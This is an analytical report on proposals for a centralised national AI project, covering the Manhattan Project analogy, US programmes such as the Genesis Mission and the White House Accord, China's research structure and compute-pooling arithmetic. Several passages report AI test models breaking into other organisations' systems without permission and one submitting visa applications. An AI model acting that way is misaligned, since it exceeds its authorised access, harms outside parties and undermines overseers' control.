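# Centralised National AI Projects and Great-Power Race Dynamics

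## What a centralised national AI project is, and the case for one

A centralised national AI project is one state-directed organisation that holds most of a country's computing power and staff for frontier AI research. In the United States, competing private companies do most of that research. Under the proposal, the federal government would combine their researchers and computing power under its direction to build human-level AI before China does. Supporters usually take the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, as their model. Critics doubt that a merger would speed up the work, and some expect it to prompt China to speed up its own.

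Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved earlier, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few maintain that it has already arrived.

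Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model without paying to train it.

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. A race is a contest in which each side speeds up, and may accept more risk, because it fears that another will arrive first. An AI race is so tense because the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Such a race can start even if nobody wants domination. When one state takes steps for its own safety, other states feel less safe and respond in kind, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues think that the possibility of world dominance through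 superintelligence could be enough to set off an intense security dilemma.

### Three degrees of centralisation

The mildest form of pooling is a shared computing facility, where the state buys chips and lends researchers time on them, and they otherwise work as before. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner dismisses a plan for a public cloud that would give academics a few hundred million dollars' worth of compute. In the same chapter, he expects companies to train models on clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028. The public cloud would cost well under one per cent as much as one of those clusters.

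In a coordinated programme, the state funds or steers many laboratories and companies without merging them. The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme of AI for science, fits this description, as would the contracts with AI companies that a congressional advisory body proposed in November 2024.

The third degree is the centralised national project, which absorbs or displaces private developers. Aschenbrenner forecasts such a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) places it at the extreme end of a spectrum of state control and outlines a legal route that would not require the government to nationalise any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A government that used those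 powers to monopolise the necessary compute would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

| | Chips | Staff | Research secrets | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing facility | The state owns a common stock and lends time on it | Stay with their employers | Stay with each team | The state decides who gets machine time |
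| Coordinated programme | Companies mostly keep their own; the state adds money and priority | Stay with their employers | Stay with each company, apart from what a contract obliges it to hand over | The state sets the goal; companies choose the means |
| Centralised national project | One organisation holds most of the country's frontier compute | One workforce, probably at a guarded site | Open to cleared staff, closed to outsiders | One chain of command that ends in the government |

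People use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" to mean either a coordinated programme or a full merger, which confuses the debate. Contracts alone leave the companies competing with each other and running separate security systems. A national project meant to end domestic racing or keep spies out would have to be much closer to a merger.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the Commission's recommendation

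People in Silicon Valley had discussed a national project for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how such a project might work. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time the essay appeared. He therefore had a business interest in the trend he was forecasting.

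He describes his main claim as a prediction. He expects that around 2026 or 2027, frightening demonstrations of what AI can do will change the mood in Washington, and that the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories may add to the alarm. The leading laboratories would then agree, more or less "voluntarily", to merge. They would form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, perhaps through defence contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. As of December 2026, it is too early to judge the forecast, because the period it covers has only begun.

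The chapter also advocates a national project, partly for reasons unrelated to China. Aschenbrenner thinks that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that courts, constitutions and military norms have restrained state power for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories failed their first test. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He thinks regulating private laboratories would be too slow when the situation may change every week. He also wants to include allied democracies in the project and offer peaceful benefits to countries that give up their own superintelligence projects. Once the initial danger has passed, he expects companies to develop civilian uses privately, much as Boeing went from building bombers to building the 707 airliner.

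He is certain that the project is coming but much less sure that it will go well. He expects the government to act late and clumsily. He admits that he is not confident it would handle the safety problems competently, but he thinks startups would do worse.

Five months after the essay, the idea reached Congress. Congress had created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report each year on the national security implications of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under two accompanying measures, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would assign a "DX Rating" to items in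 the AI supply chain, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The Commission named no sum, and neither measure deals with the theft of model weights or the safety of the systems.

The Commission also set the target oddly high. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is close to the usual meaning. It then added that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which sounds more like superintelligence.

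Despite the Manhattan label, the commissioners seem to have had a coordinated programme in mind. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He described Apollo and the Manhattan Project as contracts with industry too. Asked about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one.

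A year later, the AGI project was missing from the public text of the ten key recommendations in the Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025). The first recommendation calls for merging the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. Another would stop the sale of the most advanced chips to China and let Chinese customers only rent access through the cloud. The main technology goal is now "Quantum First" by 2030, and Breaking Defense led with the quantum proposal in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The second key recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, so it could still include some version of the AGI project.

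The most recent report also suggests, though less clearly, that the Commission has dropped the idea of a national AGI project. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on China's use of data and another on its bid to control the AI supply chain "from Wafer to Weights". It contains 30 recommendations, and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), highlights the protection of sensitive data, semiconductor production and Taiwan's resilience. Neither the chapter titles nor this coverage mentions a national AGI project. This evidence is weak because neither is a full list of what the report recommends. Kuiken, by then vice chair, had already called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation" in August 2026, when the Commission released a separate paper about Chinese data policy, according to the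 Shanghai outlet 观察者网, in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

### The case in five premises

Put as an argument, the case for centralising runs as follows.

1. The first country to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A rival is trying to build it.
3. A country that pools its chips, staff and research secrets gets there faster.
4. One project is easier to secure than several.
5. One project can afford to be careful.

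Not all supporters rely on the same premises. The Commission's 2024 recommendation needs only the first three. Aschenbrenner relies on all five but thinks the need for security would justify a government project almost by itself. The list omits how the rival would react once it learned of the merger. If that reaction cancelled the gains, a reader could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion.

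The mechanism behind premise 1 is recursive self-improvement. AI systems that can do AI research build more capable successors, which then do the same, so a country that reaches AGI a few months before its rivals might soon be far ahead in everything that depends on research. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that AI might eliminate a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running an impenetrable missile defence.

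Several things could break this chain. Self-improvement might be slow. Even if it were fast, a country would still have to procure and produce the best designs before they changed any military balance. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. The winner would also have to keep control of the superintelligence it had built, or it would gain nothing from getting there first.

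Some supporters claim much less than premise 1 needs. The Effective Altruism Forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* quotes Jacob Helberg, a commissioner in 2024, telling Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". Britain's early industrialisation caused such a shift, but Britain still could not impose its will on every rival. If AGI brings only that kind of advantage, a country can survive the setback of coming second, and the case for taking large risks to come first is much weaker.

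Premise 2 depends on what China is trying to do. China certainly wants advanced chips. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays CNBC, the Commission's 2026 report describes the Chinese military as actively seeking Nvidia's best processors, and Chinese companies as reaching such chips remotely through data centres in third countries such as Malaysia. The same article reports that China is still well behind in available computing power. But a military can want chips for drones, intelligence work or logistics without its government racing to AGI. The Commission's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy that combines openly released models with low-cost deployment in factories, logistics networks and robotics, which generates real-world data. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent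 on racing to superintelligence".

In his Axios interview, Kuiken answered such doubts by saying that Washington should assume it may be surprised at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China is further ahead than anyone thought. This is a reasonable precaution but poor evidence for premise 2, because it would apply whatever China was doing. The premise would be false if Beijing's main aim were to spread AI through its economy, and it could become true later if an American project led Beijing to change course.

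Premise 3 looks like common sense. Competing laboratories run many of the same experiments without telling each other, and each can train only as large a model as its own chips allow. A merged project could run one larger training job and give every researcher access to every laboratory's discoveries. But it could also have the usual problems of large public bodies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the ways a merger could slow the work. The premise is false if progress depends mostly on the number of independent ideas people try and only a little on the size of the largest cluster. It could also be false for a few crucial years and true afterwards, since a merger takes time to organise.

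The security argument begins with the companies' vulnerability to espionage. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Aschenbrenner writes that this help would involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres. Few private employers could impose all of these measures.

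None of this shows that there has to be only one project. A government could offer the same vetting and protection to three companies, or require them to reach the same standard, which would greatly weaken premise 4. The premise would be false if a single project attracted attacks heavy enough to outweigh its better defences. Also, if spies already work in the laboratories, a merger would bring them into the project and give them access to every company's secrets unless the vetting caught them first. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns about the current state of security but concedes that setting up and securing a national project "wouldn't be easy".

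The reasoning behind premise 5, on care, is that a laboratory with a competitor a few weeks behind can't risk stopping to test a worrying model, while a project with no domestic competitor can. Aschenbrenner proposes using some of the lead for safety, which requires a long enough lead. A project six months ahead can delay a training run by three months and stay in front, but a project two months ahead would fall behind. If the rival has copied the weights, the lead is close to zero, however long it was before. Premise 5 therefore depends on premise 4, and also on premise 3 unless the country already has a long lead.

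The project's purpose matters too. Leaders who have time to be careful may still not use it, especially if Congress has created and funded their organisation for "racing", the Commission's word. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore build in safeguards from the start: emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger, checkpoints at which the project must make an affirmative case for safety before continuing, and a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a new training run. The project would also have to keep open the option of abandoning rapid AGI development if the evidence showed that nobody could do it safely. She warns that a project without enough caution and security may damage national security more than the status quo does.

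## What the United States and China have built so far

Neither the United States nor China had a known centralised national AI project in December 2026. In both countries, competing companies trained most of the leading models on chips they owned or rented. Both governments ran large AI programmes, mainly to fund research, supply computing power and influence what companies did. A classified merger is possible but would be hard to hide, because it would have to take over the chips and staff of companies that customers and investors watch closely.

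In a federal press release, "super intelligence" can now mean any AI, including a model that predicts the structure of RNA. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government states that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it, but the flagship initiative listed there is a science programme.

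### The Genesis Mission

That programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Its legal basis is much thinner than the comparison suggests. Trump cited only a president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and he made the work subject to money Congress appropriates. An executive order of this kind directs federal agencies but can't take a company's chips or move its employees, and a later president could revoke it with a signature.

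The secretary of energy carries out the Genesis Mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The Department of Energy was chosen because it oversees the national laboratories, which house several of the world's fastest supercomputers. Some of these laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes uniting scientists, computers and data in one cooperative research system.

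The centre of that system is the American Science and Security Platform. The order requires the department to connect its supercomputers with commercial cloud computing and federal datasets. Scientists can then train models for particular fields and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of an experiment, sometimes using robotic laboratories. The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them.

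The Department of Energy picked the first 278 Genesis Mission projects on 22 July 2026 (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. Companies take part far more often as partners, and make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to deliver nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selected teams gain access to the platform, including models and software from AI companies. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department could still cancel during negotiations.

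In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, which helped bring the first-year total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One team will build a digital copy of SPARC, a fusion demonstration device, to simulate and improve its operation. Others will speed up calculations in particle physics, map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy and design microchips that survive in space. Success at any of these would produce a better scientific tool but would not bring AGI much closer.

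The Genesis Mission's funding is large for a science programme but small for a frontier AI project. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in forms such as computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A consortium of outside partners grew from about 40 organisations in July to about 70 by November. Even if all $7.5 billion went to chips, it would cover less than a tenth of one of the $100 billion clusters that Aschenbrenner expects companies to build.

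Congress has been less enthusiastic than the agencies. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers rejected the request. Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Meanwhile, the department was operating on a temporary extension of its 2026 budget, due to expire on 11 December. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis mission, told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission's impact. It is also unclear how much of the agencies' $5 billion is new money. Gil has had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

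Genesis is structured as a coordinated programme with a shared computing facility. The companies lend some computing capacity but keep their main clusters, their researchers and their trade secrets. The order requires the department to write rules on trade secrets and ownership, and research teams typically keep the rights to their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. OpenAI and Google, for example, do not have to show each other how they train their models. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reported that 24 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, sent representatives to the first official meeting on the mission in December 2025, though attending does not put them under the department's command.

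The mission also has no single product to deliver. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, so its leaders would know whether it had succeeded. At a conference in November 2026, Gil and the directors of two national laboratories avoided defining success by any single achievement, MeriTalk reported. Gil's stated goal is to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the roughly $1 trillion that the country spends on research and development each year. Such a broad target suits a programme spread over hundreds of teams, but would be strange for a crash effort to build AGI.

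Some of the order's language does suggest a step towards a centralised project. In it, Trump promised a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". The platform must be able to support large-scale model training, and it must have vetting for users and rules for classified material. A president who wanted a centralised project could start with this infrastructure and with laboratories that have experience protecting secrets. He would still need the companies' chips and researchers, but Genesis gives him no claim to them.

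### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration deals with frontier companies mostly through voluntary arrangements. In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential services such as banks and hospitals would share information about software vulnerabilities found by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported.

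Companies that sign the accord agree to four layers of control. They monitor their models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and try to ensure that the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure that problems get fixed. The accord followed a series of accidents. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

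The government has no legal means of enforcing the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method, as Business Standard pointed out. It also does not cover every major AI investor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

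The promises became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories again. The companies were to have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also aim to hold the first board committee review by the January date. If they keep to this schedule, outsiders will at least be able to tell who has done what, although the companies will still be hiring their own auditors.

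Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It is a task force of officials, not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Defense Department, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

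Clayton accepts much of the strategic case for a national project. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He wants the United States ahead because falling behind would increase the risks from its adversaries. Yet officials said the Force would leave risk management mainly to industry. Its charter directs it to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements to the federal response under existing authorities.

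Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, giving it 120 days to report to Trump. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027. It will cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The administration can extend the Force's term or transfer its work to an agency.

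According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, officials at the meeting set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and Clayton said the government would pursue wrongdoing through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. They did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action.

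Michael's committee may matter most for centralisation. He is to develop a system through which laboratories give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times. The government would then have information about failures across the whole industry that no single company has. This is some of the information a central project would need, but companies would still make the decisions about training.

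The Force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a study of AI risk, which Sacks will lead. The council's members include Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who both signed the accord, as well as Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Oracle's Larry Ellison, according to MeriTalk's *Trump names tech executives to PCAST to shape federal tech science policy*. These people understand the technology, but they probably wouldn't recommend a merger because they would be among the first to lose control of it.

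Other parts of the government have also set up AI bodies, none of which runs a frontier laboratory. The annual defence law for fiscal 2026 (Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*) required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI by April, with members including the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. In the announcement, Attorney General Todd Blanche promised that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

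### What Washington could do by law

The president already has stronger powers than those the accord relies on. Most of them are in the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Title I contains the powers over contracts and supplies that Hastings-Woodhouse's legal route relies on. Title III covers loans, purchases and other support for expanding production. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from companies, and section 708 gives competitors some protection from antitrust law when they make agreements at the government's request.

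A president could do a lot with these tools if the companies cooperated. He could have Nvidia fill a government cluster's orders first, reserve space in commercial data centres, and sponsor an agreement under which the laboratories shared research and divided up the work. The result would look a lot like the more or less voluntary merger in Aschenbrenner's forecast. The act defines national defence broadly, to include the protection of critical infrastructure as well as weapons.

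If the companies resisted, the legal limits on the president's power would matter. Before using Title I of the Defense Production Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing serious disruption. Advanced chips might pass this test. A government monopoly on frontier compute would be harder to justify, because a court would have to decide whether Congress meant a law about supplying the military to allow what amounts to a ban on private frontier training.

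The government's power to decide what a company produces is also uncertain. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. AI companies already sell access to their models, so an order for more access fits the act easily. An order for a version without the usual safeguards, or for a new training run to the government's design, is more doubtful. The company could argue that this is a different product, and the government could reply that it is the same product on different terms.

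Staff are a bigger obstacle. The act gives the president no power to make researchers work for him, and they could resign if he took over their employer's data centre. Without them, the chips and model weights would still be valuable, but the project would lose much of the knowledge it was meant to pool.

A president who wanted to seize the AI laboratories outright would probably need a new law. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Even with a new law, the Constitution would require the government to pay the shareholders. Democrats won majorities in the November 2026 midterms, as Engadget noted,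 so the president would also have to persuade the opposition to pass the law.

Presidents have so far used the act only lightly on AI companies. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used it to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He did not carry out the threat, but the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and the company sued.

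That dispute was about the terms on which the government could use a model. Hegseth never proposed merging Anthropic with its competitors, and the punishment pushed the company further from the state. Still, the dispute is the clearest sign so far that officials see the act as a way to overrule an AI developer. It also shows how much they prefer threats and contracts to the legal fight a takeover would bring.

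### The argument over nationalisation

Some people want the government to own frontier AI outright. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalisation in the online publication Zeteo in 2026, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against it. Events that year lend some support to both positions.

A supporter of public ownership can point first to the accord, in which companies whose models had escaped during tests promised in response to supervise themselves. The companies hire their own auditors, and the government cannot fine them for failing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce any concrete protections. Public ownership would go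 well beyond what either of them asked for, but it would solve the enforcement problem, because an owner can stop a training run without first proving that somebody broke a rule.

Opponents of state ownership can cite the Anthropic dispute. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was private, and a state-owned laboratory would have had much less freedom to refuse. State ownership would also make the government both the operator of the most dangerous systems and the judge of their safety. Congress would control the budget, and Genesis did not get the money the White House requested even though it is popular with scientists and has projects in all 50 states. A national laboratory that faced a similar budget fight every year might have trouble keeping researchers whom private companies pay very well.

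The objection about enforcement seems to support binding regulation more than nationalisation, since an inspector with the power to halt training would address most of it. Supporters of public ownership need a further reason to think regulation would fail, such as the speed of AI progress or the companies' political influence.

People debating these projects also confuse nationalising laboratories with merging them. A government could nationalise several laboratories and keep them competing, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos and Livermore. It could also merge the laboratories and let a private contractor run the combined laboratory. Ownership determines who profits and who appoints the managers. Only a merger would end duplicated experiments or give one team all the chips, so the strategic case from the previous section supports centralisation more directly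 than it supports nationalisation.

### How China organises its research

China's best-known AI models come from companies, although outsiders often assume that the country already has a national project because the Communist Party has so much power over the economy. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, which financed it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent built their models with profits from online shopping, video and games, and start-ups such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu raised money from investors. These companies compete for customers and researchers much as American ones do. Several release their model weights openly, which lets domestic rivals learn from them without any order from Beijing.

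State-backed laboratories work alongside the companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city, trained some of China's first very large models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory develops its own family of models, and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has worked with Huawei on training with Chinese chips. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence explicitly aims to build AGI, using methods that depend less on ever larger language models. These institutions have different local sponsors and research agendas.

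Chinese cities also support AI developers. In 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to promote general-purpose AI, covering computing power, data and research. Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities have offered companies vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting compute. Local governments also invest directly, and in 2025 funds tied to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu. Each city wants to host the next successful company, so public money tends to support more developers rather than combine them.

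Ownership of compute is just as scattered. Alibaba and the other large technology companies run big clusters for themselves and their cloud customers. In February 2025, Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The state telecommunications companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, have also built large data centres. Local governments have too, partly under a 2022 national plan to put more computing capacity in the west of the country, where power is cheaper.

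Training a frontier model requires thousands of fast chips that work closely together, but many of China's local public data-centre projects bought smaller or less suitable systems. Press reports in 2025 said a lot of this new capacity was idle. Beijing wants to link the country's data centres into one computing network, which would help companies find spare machines for everyday work but would not make distant data centres with different chips equivalent to one large cluster.

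The Chinese state has powers that Washington lacks or rarely uses. Since 2023, companies have had to go through a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. State investors hold small stakes in subsidiaries of some technology companies, including ByteDance, and can appoint a director. In 2025 officials discouraged purchases of certain Nvidia chips and told data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. According to press reports that year, officials also advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

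National plans show how Beijing uses this influence. The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on using AI in industry, science and public services, and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI-enabled devices and agents by 2027. These plans specify where to apply AI and whose chips to use, but let companies decide most of the details of how to build better models.

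China is therefore closer to a coordinated programme than to a merger, although its state directs companies more firmly than Washington does. It could also move to a merger with less legal trouble. No Chinese court is likely to stop the leadership from requisitioning a data centre, and a company told to share its research would have few ways to refuse. The obstacles would be practical, such as getting rival teams to work together and moving them onto common hardware. China's present structure is better evidence of what its government has chosen so far than of what it would do if it believed an American project was about to win.

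The table places the main efforts on the three degrees of centralisation as of December 2026.

| Effort | Who holds the compute | What the state directs | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | National laboratories, with some capacity from companies | Scientific challenges and the choice of projects | Coordinated programme that includes a shared computing facility |
| White House Accord (US) | The companies | Nothing it can enforce; companies promise controls and audits | None: voluntary self-regulation |
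| Super Intelligence Force (US) | The companies | Federal policy, incident reporting and advice to the president | None: oversight and coordination among agencies |
| Frontier companies (China) | The companies and their cloud providers | Registration, chip purchases and priorities for using AI | Coordinated programme, with competing developers |
| State-backed laboratories (China) | The laboratories and their public or corporate partners | Funding and broad research goals | Coordinated programme, with separate institutions |
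| City compute schemes (China) | Local governments, telecommunications companies and cloud providers | Subsidies and access to machines | Shared computing facility |

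## Whether pooling resources speeds up AI research

Pooling compute, reducing duplicated work and sharing research secrets could put an American project several months ahead of where the country's largest laboratory would otherwise be, but the merger could easily cause an equally long delay.

Only compute has good public numbers behind it, so the calculation starts there.

### The pooling arithmetic

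Suppose the compute used for the best models grows g-fold a year, and a merger gives one project k times as much compute as the largest laboratory has. Without the merger, that laboratory would have reached the same amount after t years, where g^t = k. The merger therefore gains ln(k)/ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, merging four equal laboratories gives the combined project four times the compute of any one of them, a gain of about 10 months. If the largest laboratory already holds 40% of the total, the merger multiplies its compute by only 2.5, and the gain is about 7 months.

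Pooling gives the project a one-time jump in compute but doesn't make its compute grow faster. The day after the merger, the project has more chips than any one company had, but the country has the same number as before. If the project's compute then grows fivefold a year, as the largest laboratory's would have done, the project stays 10 months ahead of where that laboratory would have been. For the lead to grow, something else would have to speed up the project.

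The real shares are less equal than in the first example and more equal than in the second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-supplied American developers were using in December 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
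|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Together they had about 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's amount. With k at 3.5 and g at 5, the gain is a little over 9 months. Uncertainty in the inputs does not change the result much. Epoch AI's 90% range for g is 4 to 6, which gives a gain of about 8 to 11 months. If Google DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its range and the others stayed the same, k would be 2.8 and the gain would be between 7 and 8 months.

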